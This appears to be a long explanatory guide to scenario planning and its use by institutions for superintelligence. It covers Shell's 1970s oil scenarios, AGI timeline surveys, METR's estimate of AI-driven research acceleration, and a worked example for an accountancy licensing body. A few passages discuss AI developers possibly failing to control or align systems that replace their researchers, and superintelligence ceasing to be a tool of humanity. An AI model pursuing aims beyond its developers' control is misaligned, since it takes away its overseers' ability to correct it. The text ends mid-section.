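# Scenario planning for superintelligence and its use by institutions outside government

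## What scenario planning is and why superintelligence strains it

Scenario planning is a method for preparing an organisation for several possible futures instead of predicting one. A small group writes a few accounts of how the world could change, and managers then examine how their plans would fare in each. The method grew out of American military research in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Companies and public bodies now use it widely, and some institutions have begun to apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Shell's planners knew a great deal about the supply of oil, which was their subject. Nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligence, so scenarios about it must rely on weaker evidence.

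### Scenarios, forecasts and drivers

A scenario is an account of how the present could develop into one particular future. People write scenarios to prepare for such futures, whether or not they expect them to come. Scholars have long complained that nobody agrees on what the word means, but *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) collected 77 definitions, counted the words in them, and found a good deal of agreement. It combined the most frequent words into a composite definition: a story about the future that is possible and plausible, that concerns forces outside the planners' control, and that belongs to a set of differing alternatives. The agreement may be narrower than it looks, because only the word "future" occurs in a majority of the definitions (53 of the 77) and the paper drew mainly on the tradition that came out of Shell.

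"Plausible" here means that an event could happen, not that it is likely. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, therefore treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and does not rank them.

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely it is, and events can later prove it right or wrong. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Pierre Wack, the economist who led Shell's scenario work, used this case in *Scenarios* (Wack 1985), his account of that work. He accepted that forecasts are reasonably accurate most of the time, because the world usually changes little, but objected that they fail at the major shifts, when a company most needs them. Scenarios avoid that kind of failure, but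 it is harder to hold their writers to account, because nobody can say the exercise was wrong if three out of four scenarios never come about.

A driver is a factor whose value distinguishes one future from another. Some reports call it a parameter or a driving force. In an early trial at Shell's French company, planners chose two drivers: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open up its oil market. Each could turn out in two ways, which gave four scenarios. Wack found the result disappointing because crossing two obvious uncertainties produced simple, conflicting strategies that managers could not choose between.

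### From Kahn to Shell

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre. Herman Kahn worked from 1948 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute serving the US military, where he wrote hypothetical stories about how a nuclear war might unfold. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland relate, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested calling them scenarios, and Kahn liked the name because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting. Kahn later took the technique to companies through the Hudson Institute. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives, dates the company's first exercise to 1967, when Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined a Hudson study of the world up to the year 2000. The study's two main futures were a world of free trade and harmony and a world of protectionism and government control.

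Shell was then planning with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed, in Wack's words, "more of the same". Its longer-range studies suggested instead that demand for oil was rising so fast that spare capacity would soon disappear and power would pass from buyers to sellers. In 1971 the planners used these findings to write four scenarios. One continued existing trends without surprises. In the others, producing governments took a much larger share of the revenue, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power displaced oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but Shell's top managers found nothing in them to act on.

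The planners then switched to studying the main actors one at a time. They compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its capacity to spend the income usefully. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had ample oil, but at the production levels the companies wanted, it would earn more than it could sensibly spend. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a strong reason to keep pumping as fast as consumers wished.

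Wack's group presented the results in September 1972 as two families of scenarios. In the A family, supply was disrupted in 1975, when the Tehran agreement between oil companies and producing countries came up for renegotiation. The three A scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody responded. In the B family, enough oil remained available. The planners wrote the B family largely to discredit it, by showing managers who wanted to believe in continued growth what else they would have to believe. One version, the "three miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

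### What the exercise foresaw

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo and prices soared. Four decades later, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it." There is some truth in this, since the planners had identified a real mechanism, the producers' interest in restricting output, and had presented it to top management a year before the embargo.

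Shell's scenarios were less accurate on dates and quantities. The 1972 scenarios placed the disruption about two years too late and attributed it to revenues and supply, with no war as the trigger. By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as certain but, as Wack wrote, did not know how soon it would come or how high prices would go. Prices rose much higher than the scenarios had projected. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls that the highest scenario in Shell's January 1973 planning book had oil rising to only $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who joined the company as chief economist a year later, had privately told its chairman to expect $10 to $12, and he reports that the actual rise was in line with this. He also found that Shell had understated the damage to growth and the rise in inflation.

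Shell did not always act on its scenarios' warnings. Wack estimated that in the months after the September 1972 presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were actively preparing for the A family. Not every action that followed from a scenario was a good one, either. Jefferson traces Shell's costly 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor business, to earlier scenarios in which expensive oil gave way to coal and nuclear power. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

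Wack and Jefferson each had a stake in the story, since Wack was describing his own work and Jefferson was correcting colleagues with whom he had disagreed. *Ghost in a Shell*, a more distant account, concludes that later consultants turned the episode into a myth. It also notes, as the popular version does not, that Shell took the scenarios to the British and American governments to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. A company that shows its scenarios to governments may be trying to shape the future as well as prepare for it, so readers of any published scenario should ask what its authors stand to gain.

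### Three schools with different aims

*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts scenario planning into three schools. Shell's approach became the best known of them. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* distinguishes the schools by whether they concern plausible, preferred or probable futures.

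Shell's school, called intuitive logics, aims at plausible futures. A group picks the most important uncertainties and writes a few stories without attaching probabilities to them. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) describes the purpose as exploring the limits of what is possible, with participants settling by discussion what counts as plausible. In the basic version, the stories describe conditions around the organisation doing the planning but leave out the organisation itself, and managers work out afterwards how it would cope.

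The French school, *la prospective*, starts from the future that people want. The philosopher Gaston Berger set its direction in the 1950s, and Michel Godet later became one of its main practitioners. In *Future memories*, Godet (2010) writes that the school focuses less on possible futures than on desirable ones, and that it aims to bring about desired change as well as prepare for expected change. Its typical product is a normative scenario, which describes a recommended future and how to reach it. Godet thinks futurists have written too many scenarios since the early 1990s and started too few projects, and he accepts part of the blame.

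The probabilistic school looks for likely futures, and it relies on quantitative models and experts who can run them. Crawford places two techniques in this school. Trend-impact analysis extends a trend from past data, then adjusts it for events that might change it. Cross-impact analysis estimates how one event would change the chances of others. The schools overlap, since Wright and colleagues note that the French school also works with probabilities. Their different aims still matter in practice, because a charity deciding what kind of AI future to campaign for needs a normative scenario, which would be a poor tool for a pension fund checking whether its investments could survive a shock.

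### Why superintelligence is a harder subject

A scenario exercise about advanced AI has to distinguish several terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, though definitions vary and anyone using the term should specify which one they mean. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which could in principle take months or decades. Diffusion is the spread of an existing AI capability through the economy and society. It can be slow even when the technology advances quickly, so a scenario about AGI may be mostly about diffusion and not include superintelligence at all. A singularity is a supposed point at which AI-driven change becomes so fast or strange that earlier ways of predicting the future fail.

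Superintelligence has no precedent, and therefore no base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have occurred in the past. Wright and colleagues explain that planners can calculate a probability when they know the structure of a situation, as with dice, or when they have records of similar events. For a unique event they have neither. The economist G. L. S. Shackle, on whose work they draw, also argued that decision makers cannot even list all the outcomes that would need probabilities. Experts can still offer probabilities for the arrival of superintelligence, and stating a number makes it easier for others to dispute the belief behind it. But the number is still a judgement that cannot be calibrated against earlier cases. This weakens the probabilistic school most, but it also affects intuitive logics, because if plausibility is whatever a group agrees to find reasonable, the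 result will depend heavily on who is in the group.

Experts also dispute whether superintelligence is possible soon, and some doubt that it is possible at all. By 1973, by contrast, Shell's planners took an oil disruption as given and asked only about its date, its size and the reactions to it. An institution that writes only scenarios in which superintelligence arrives assumes the most contested point. Shell's planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in 1973, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, and used them to estimate how much the company would regret having prepared too early. An institution can do the same with a scenario in which AI improves but superintelligence does not appear.

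Superintelligence differs most from oil in its actors and mechanisms. Shell's planners knew who the producers were, how much oil each had and how much each needed to spend. They could also put themselves in another party's place. Wack wrote of Iran's likely change of policy, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way." A planner cannot reason like this about a system that does not exist, whose aims are unknown and whose abilities would by definition exceed the planner's own. Shell knew the actors and had decades of market data, yet its highest price scenario still fell far short of the actual price. Figures in a superintelligence scenario, such as a date or a growth rate, deserve less trust than Shell's price figures.

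Superintelligence could also change the institution that is doing the planning. Oil at $12 a barrel would force Shell to change its investments, but Shell would still be a company with managers who chose between options. A professional body that licenses accountants can't assume the same about itself, because in some scenarios nobody needs human accountants, and in others AI systems make most of the body's own decisions. Planners usually leave the organisation out of the scenario and ask afterwards how it would cope. This doesn't work when the scenario may eliminate the organisation or the people who would decide how it responds.

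Parts of the subject can still be known. Wack distinguished true uncertainties from "predetermined elements", which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can say with confidence that the towns downstream will flood within days. In AI, predetermined elements include data centres under construction and capabilities that exist but have not yet spread. The companies that build the systems and the governments that might restrain them are also known. An analysis like Shell's can therefore support the early part of a scenario, perhaps up to the start of a takeoff. After that, authors have little except argument and imagination to rely on, and if there were a singularity in the strict sense, even those would fail. A useful exercise marks where in the scenario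 this change occurs and concentrates on decisions that the institution must make before it.

### The steps of an exercise

Outlines of the work differ in detail. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, give eight stages, which run from setting the agenda to writing the storylines, and follow them with a table that sets strategic options against scenarios. Doganova, in *The scenario method*, gives four, and makes checking the quality of the scenarios a stage of its own. For superintelligence the opening stage needs extra room, because participants may not mean the same thing by the word. Combined and adapted in this way, the steps are:

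1. Set the question and the time horizon, and write down the assumptions, including the definitions of AGI and superintelligence.
2. List the drivers, choose those that matter most and are hardest to predict, and combine their values into a small set of scenarios. Morphological analysis, which lists every combination and strikes out the unusable ones, is one way to do this.
3. Write the scenarios out as chains of cause and effect and, where it helps, have participants play one through.
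4. Check each scenario, and the set as a whole, before anyone relies on them.
5. Test the institution's options against every scenario, decide what to do, and agree which observable events would reopen the decision.

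## Setting the question and writing down the assumptions

An exercise about superintelligence should begin with a decision that somebody has to make, such as "Should we redesign our accountancy qualification for students who enrol in 2030?" The group can then tell which uncertainties matter by asking whether each one would change the answer. A broad question like "How will AI change accountancy?" doesn't give them that test. Naming the decision also settles who should take part, in this case the committee that sets the syllabus and the people who would pay for a new one.

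The time horizon depends on how long the institution will take to carry out the same decision and how long the results will last. Suppose a professional body decides in 2027 to create a new accounting qualification. If it needs three years to design the qualification and three to teach it, the first accountants will qualify in 2033 and may expect to work into the 2070s. Planners should examine the years to 2033 closely and the decades after that in less detail. Some forecasters now think superintelligence could arrive before 2033, so the body may also need to make a smaller decision that it can carry out within a year.

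### Capability, deployment and transformation

The group must also agree on which event it is planning for. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that people often treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products include the capability. Societal transformation starts when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs, security or international politics. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

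The gaps between the stages can be long or short. American factories took two to four decades to get industry-wide productivity gains from electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Which stage matters most depends on the decision. A company's security team should plan around capability, because a system that can break into networks is dangerous before anyone sells it. The accountants' body cares more about deployment, because its students will struggle once firms stop hiring trainees.

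"AGI" needs the same care, because Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of it. One is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Top-expert-dominating AI" sets a higher bar, since it must match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so nobody could confirm its arrival until the change was under way. A definition drawn from psychology is based on ten areas of human cognition, and by that measure GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. In wargames run in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with the definition they used and the time they thought they had.

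### How definitions move the dates

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading venues. One group estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The forecasts were 69 years apart, even though machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job.

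Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the task and occupation questions differed. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations. The format of the question changed the answers even for a single event. People who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of others, who gave the chance for a set of fixed years, implied 34 years.

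Anyone who writes that "experts expect AGI in 2047" has therefore picked one wording out of several. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their report and then checked it, warn against this but describe the 2047 event inconsistently, in one place as AI outperforming humans at every task and in another as AI doing most professions as well as a typical person.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey conducted in April and May 2026, uses a stricter description of the event. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before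 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

It is easy to leave out the "if so" when quoting this forecast. An 80% chance that AGI arrives, with even odds that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The definition also excludes any system that a company keeps for its own use, however capable. The panel answered half a year before new evidence from inside one AI company led several forecasters to predict much earlier dates.

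### Continued progress and investment

Once the group has settled on the event, it can write down its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues trace the experts' disagreement to three questions: whether scaling up present methods will be enough for AGI, how quickly such abilities would spread, and how fast systems would improve once they reached human level. An institution also has to take a view on AI's role in research, control, who holds the systems, and its own survival.

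Most AI scenarios assume that companies will keep spending and that the spending will keep producing better systems. So far it has. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and performance has improved regularly with it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his March 2025 forecast and found that all four drivers of progress he had named were still working: training on large bodies of data, further training by trial and reward, giving models longer to think, and software that lets them act as agents. Revenue is growing too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) puts the growth in the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

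AI has had "winters" before, when research slowed for years, and Sarma and colleagues think a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause another. They also point out that investment is weaker evidence of future progress than it looks, because the companies that spend most also make the boldest predictions, and some may be spending because they fear a rival. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, so more computing power will not make them generally intelligent. In a stronger version of this argument, such models also could not invent the methods to replace them.

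Some specific predictions of a slowdown can already be checked against events. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that the fast recent growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Anthropic's internal data up to October 2026 point against a slowdown, though they use a different measure. The sceptics' case is weaker than it was a year ago, but a plateau could still begin next year.

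Sarma and colleagues propose testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on unfamiliar kinds of problems and long chains of reasoning, as well as on benchmarks. For investment, the indicator is whether revenue keeps pace with spending. Their report largely assumes that the trend continues and does not develop the stagnation scenario. An institution that plans far ahead should develop it, for the same reason that Shell's planners wrote "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came late.

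### AI's contribution to AI research

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

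The figure of two is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data on unreleased models made it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz accepts that this reading was defensible before those data, based on public models alone.

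If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training and on better algorithms, which make each unit of computing power go further. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get four units in place of two while computing power still adds one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra puts the required speed-up in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
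2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times.

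Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve little weight alone. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey on model use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but people may still be no better at judging their own speed.

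Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, emphasises bottlenecks outside coding, though not all his colleagues agree with him. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and every project needs both in fixed proportion, then even instantaneous coding would only double their output. Cotra's figure requires AI to speed up nearly everything a researcher does, including choosing what to try. The dispute is therefore about how much research work besides coding AI can now do.

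Repeating METR's assessment with fewer redactions and at least one other company would do the most to settle the matter. The share of research tasks that AI performs is less informative because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, growing automation may be needed just to maintain the old pace of research.

### The speed of takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers have mostly argued about how long this would take, and they measure it differently.

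Sarma and colleagues compare two definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would upset most institutions' plans. A three-year takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. A planning group should therefore write down a number of months or years instead of a word like "slow".

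Christiano argues that takeoff will be gradual because systems that speed up research a little will come before systems that speed it up a lot. He expects people to use the weaker systems first, see their effects and have time to respond. Those who expect a rapid takeoff reply that AI could speed up its own development inside a laboratory, compressing years of progress into months or weeks before outsiders notice. Others expect neither. They think bottlenecks will persist and that a decade or more could separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence, since ideas become harder to find and AI may do little to relieve shortages of hardware or data.

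METR's assessment partly supports each side. As gradualists would expect, acceleration became visible well before AI had replaced the researchers, at least to a team with inside access. But according to Lorica, the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the finding does not rule out obstacles that appear later.

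In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ask when AI will be so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

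These dates deserve attention, but an institution should not plan on them alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the probability of an acceleration as large as the one the project now infers from METR at under 4%. The project says it does not yet know why the model was wrong. Several of its simpler extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they rely on overlapping data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The next year should help decide between the positions. If the pace of progress keeps rising through 2027, the case for long-lasting bottlenecks will be hard to defend. If it levels off at about twice the old rate, Cotra's "if" condition will not have been met.

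### Diffusion and AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Sarma and colleagues give reasons for this position that have little to do with how capable the systems are. Regulators have to approve them, lawyers have to decide who is liable, firms have to reorganise, somebody has to build the robots and factories, and workers and voters may resist. Someone who accepts these reasons can still expect AGI within a few years.

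The opposing argument is that very capable systems would remove many of these obstacles themselves. People have to fit current software into an organisation, but a system that learned on the job could do that work itself. Firms and countries that waited would also fall behind their competitors. If this argument is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because dynamos could not help people redesign factories.

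Current evidence fits both accounts. A study of Danish workers found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. This could mean that AI spreads slowly, or that it was too early to see effects, as it would have been in the first decades of electricity. The revenue growth Todd reports is better evidence of adoption than user numbers, because customers are paying, but it does not show that they have changed how they work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a "technology of the century", and another 35% that it would rank higher. Supporters of the normal-technology view also compare AI to electricity, so the two camps may disagree more about speed than about eventual importance.

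Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradual evidence can settle this question, because the dispute is about systems far more capable than today's. An institution can at least track changes in its own field. The accountants' body could count the trainees firms hire each year and record which parts of an audit those firms let AI complete without a human check.

Diffusion and takeoff can also happen at different speeds. If progress is rapid inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them, the accountants could see a stable job market for years and then a sudden change when a company decides to release its best systems. Until then, they would learn little from the job market about how capable those systems had become.

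### Control and the number of actors

Many scenarios treat AI as a tool that does what its owner wants. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, rejected this assumption in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Lifland and colleagues say more specifically that companies are not on track to align AI that can replace their researchers, meaning to give it aims that match the developers' own. They say that using such misaligned AI to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position.

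The case for control depends largely on developers having enough time. In a gradual takeoff, they could study each generation of systems and correct its faults before building the next, and persistent bottlenecks would give them more time to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low, although it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But low risk from today's models is weak evidence about the risks of superintelligence.

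Researchers disagree about whether superhuman AI would turn out well, and many are individually uncertain. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. No test on present systems can settle the question, because the systems in dispute would be more capable than the people testing them. A developer that repeatedly and correctly predicted how its next model would behave would have better grounds for confidence than one that only found and fixed faults afterwards.

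A scenario should also specify who controls the AI, because a company could control its system perfectly and use it against everyone else's wishes. If rapid self-improvement gives the leader a growing advantage, one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. METR's data may be weak evidence of this, since the acceleration was smaller when other companies' models were included. But Sarma and colleagues report that four companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025 and that each briefly led the benchmarks, which suggests a closer race. Theft could also spread the technology. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the trained model itself.

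The useful measure is the gap in months between the best system inside any company and the best that others can use. Published rankings miss part of this gap because companies keep stronger models for internal use. The accountants' body can compare suppliers and refuse bad terms if the gap stays small, but it may have to accept whatever terms the leading company offers if that company is years ahead.

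### The survival of familiar institutions

Planners seldom write down their assumptions that courts will enforce contracts, that money will keep its value or that their own organisation will exist. History gives these assumptions some support. Courts, universities and professional bodies changed with electrification and computers but did not disappear. Institutions also help determine how AI spreads. As long as the law requires a licensed person to sign a company's accounts, an AI system that could do the audit alone is not allowed to.

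The case against assuming that today's institutions will survive begins with bodies like those that license accountants, since the licence would lose much of its purpose if people no longer did the work. Legislatures and courts also need time to adapt, and a takeoff of a few months would give them very little. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 11% chance that AI would rank with the rise of humans by 2040, the highest level on the scale they used. It is hard to see why today's institutions would survive a change of that size.

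This assumption has less evidence behind it than any other, because nobody has seen an institution go through such a change. It helps to split it into parts that can fail separately. For example, the law may still require a human auditor in 2033 even though students no longer think the qualification is worth its price. A body could also keep its name and offices while AI systems made its decisions. One early sign would be whether organisations that hand decisions to AI can still take them back when they want to.

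### Planning for a future defined as unpredictable

The word "singularity" creates a logical problem for scenario writers. Elon University's record of early predictions about the internet quotes Vinge's reason for the name: "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." In his 1993 essay, Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they extrapolated as carefully as they could. If he was right, any scenario about life after a singularity seems to defeat itself. To the extent that readers can learn something reliable from it, the event it describes was not a singularity in his sense. Asking only for plausibility does not help, because a group that knows nothing about a world cannot judge what could happen in it.

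One reply is that planning concerns the years before the singularity. Every decision an institution can make today falls in that period, including the accountants' decision about 2030. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity, but he also wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people were free to establish its initial conditions. A scenario can cover the years in which companies, governments and professions set those conditions, and end before the singularity.

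Another reply is that people can reason about some broad outcomes without knowing the details. After a singularity, people will either be alive or not, and if they are alive, they will either be able to overrule the machines or not. These classes logically cover every case, so a group can list them without predicting anything. Sometimes it is also possible to predict the outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, a weak chess player can safely predict that a grandmaster will beat them, but not which moves the grandmaster will make. However, that prediction depends on knowing what the grandmaster is trying to do, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do. An institution can use these classes to decide which outcomes to work towards or against, but not to work out how likely each one is or what daily life would be like in it.

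These replies justify planning for the approach to the singularity, but not writing a detailed story of 2060. A group may still want to write one to find out what it hopes for, particularly as some people treat the singularity as an almost religious idea. It should label such a story as a normative scenario. Many people also use "singularity" loosely, to mean very fast change. That usage avoids the logical difficulty, but the group then has to specify what is changing and how fast.

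### A register of assumptions

A register of assumptions puts all this on one page. Each row lists a claim, the evidence for it, the people who dispute it and the scenarios that depend on it. The example below is for the accountants' body, which has drafted four scenarios. In *Stall*, AI stops improving in 2027. In *Slow spread*, AI can do most of an accountant's work by 2029, but firms take 15 years to rely on it. In *Quick spread*, firms take three years to rely on it and can choose between several suppliers. In *Takeoff*, one company reaches superintelligence by 2030.

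| Claim | Evidence for it | Who disputes it | Scenarios that fail without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving after 2027 at least as fast as in 2025 | Growth in computing power; all four of Todd's drivers still working | LeCun and others who expect present methods to fall short | *Slow spread*, *Quick spread*, *Takeoff* |
| AI at least doubles the pace of AI research at a leading company by 2028 | METR's estimate for Anthropic, with most of the key evidence redacted | Kwa, who stresses bottlenecks outside coding | *Takeoff* |
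| Superintelligence follows within two years of fully automated AI research | Cotra's extrapolation, if acceleration compounds | Those who expect bottlenecks to last a decade or more | *Takeoff* |
| Most firms rely on AI for audits within three years of its being able to do them | Fast revenue growth at AI companies | Narayanan and Kapoor | *Quick spread* |
| Developers can control AI that matches their best researchers | Low risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models | Lifland and colleagues | *Slow spread*, *Quick spread* |
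| At least three companies sell AI of similar quality in 2032 | Four rival releases within 25 days in 2025 | Those who expect one project to pull far ahead | *Quick spread* |
| The law still requires a human to sign company accounts in 2033 | Present law, and the slow pace of legal change | Anyone who expects a takeoff before then | *Stall*, *Slow spread* |

Claims need dates and quantities so that people can tell when one has failed. Unlike the claim about three years, "AI will transform auditing" could stay in a register forever because it has no deadline. The evidence column should record what the group has seen, including the evidence's weaknesses, and the entry will sometimes be "none". Under disputes, it is better to name critics than to write "some experts", because the group can look up a named critic's reasons, and the critic may agree to come and argue the point.

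To fill in the last column, the group supposes that a claim is false and checks whether each scenario could still happen as written. If none could, the whole set depends on that claim, and the group should write another scenario that doesn't. The accountants added *Stall* after noticing that their other three scenarios all depended on AI continuing to improve.

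## Building a set of scenarios from the main uncertainties

Each disputed claim in a register of assumptions could turn out true or false, so the accountants' seven claims allow 2^7 = 128 futures, more than any committee will read about. Methods for reducing these to a handful differ in how many drivers they keep and how they decide which combinations to drop.

### Crossing two drivers

Many groups that use intuitive logics keep only two drivers. The two-axis method has four steps:

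1. List the drivers. Participants write down everything that could change the answer to their question. The accountants' list might include how far AI improves, how quickly firms come to rely on it, whether the law still requires a human signature, and how many companies sell the AI.
2. Rank the drivers by importance and uncertainty. Each participant can give every driver two scores from 1 to 5. An important driver whose value is fairly certain goes into all the stories as background. An uncertain driver that would not affect the decision drops out.
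3. Cross the two drivers that score highest on both. The group picks two contrasting values for each and draws them as the axes of a grid. The drivers should be independent enough for all four corners to be possible.
4. Write a story for each corner that explains how the present could lead there.

Suppose the accountants choose two uncertainties: whether AI keeps improving after 2027, and whether firms take three years or 15 to rely on it. Their existing scenarios *Slow spread* and *Quick spread* cover the two combinations in which AI keeps improving. *Stall* covers the one in which AI stops improving and firms are slow to use it. They have not yet considered the last combination, in which AI stops improving but firms rush to rely on it anyway. Those firms would hire few trainees but still need experienced people for the work AI cannot do, so they could run short of accountants in the 2030s.

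The grid has no corner for *Takeoff*, which would need a third value on the first axis. *Takeoff* is also the only scenario with one dominant supplier, a difference that neither axis covers. Two axes are easy to draw and remember, and they can help planners find scenarios, but they can just as easily lead planners to miss one.

### A two-axis study of superintelligence and health

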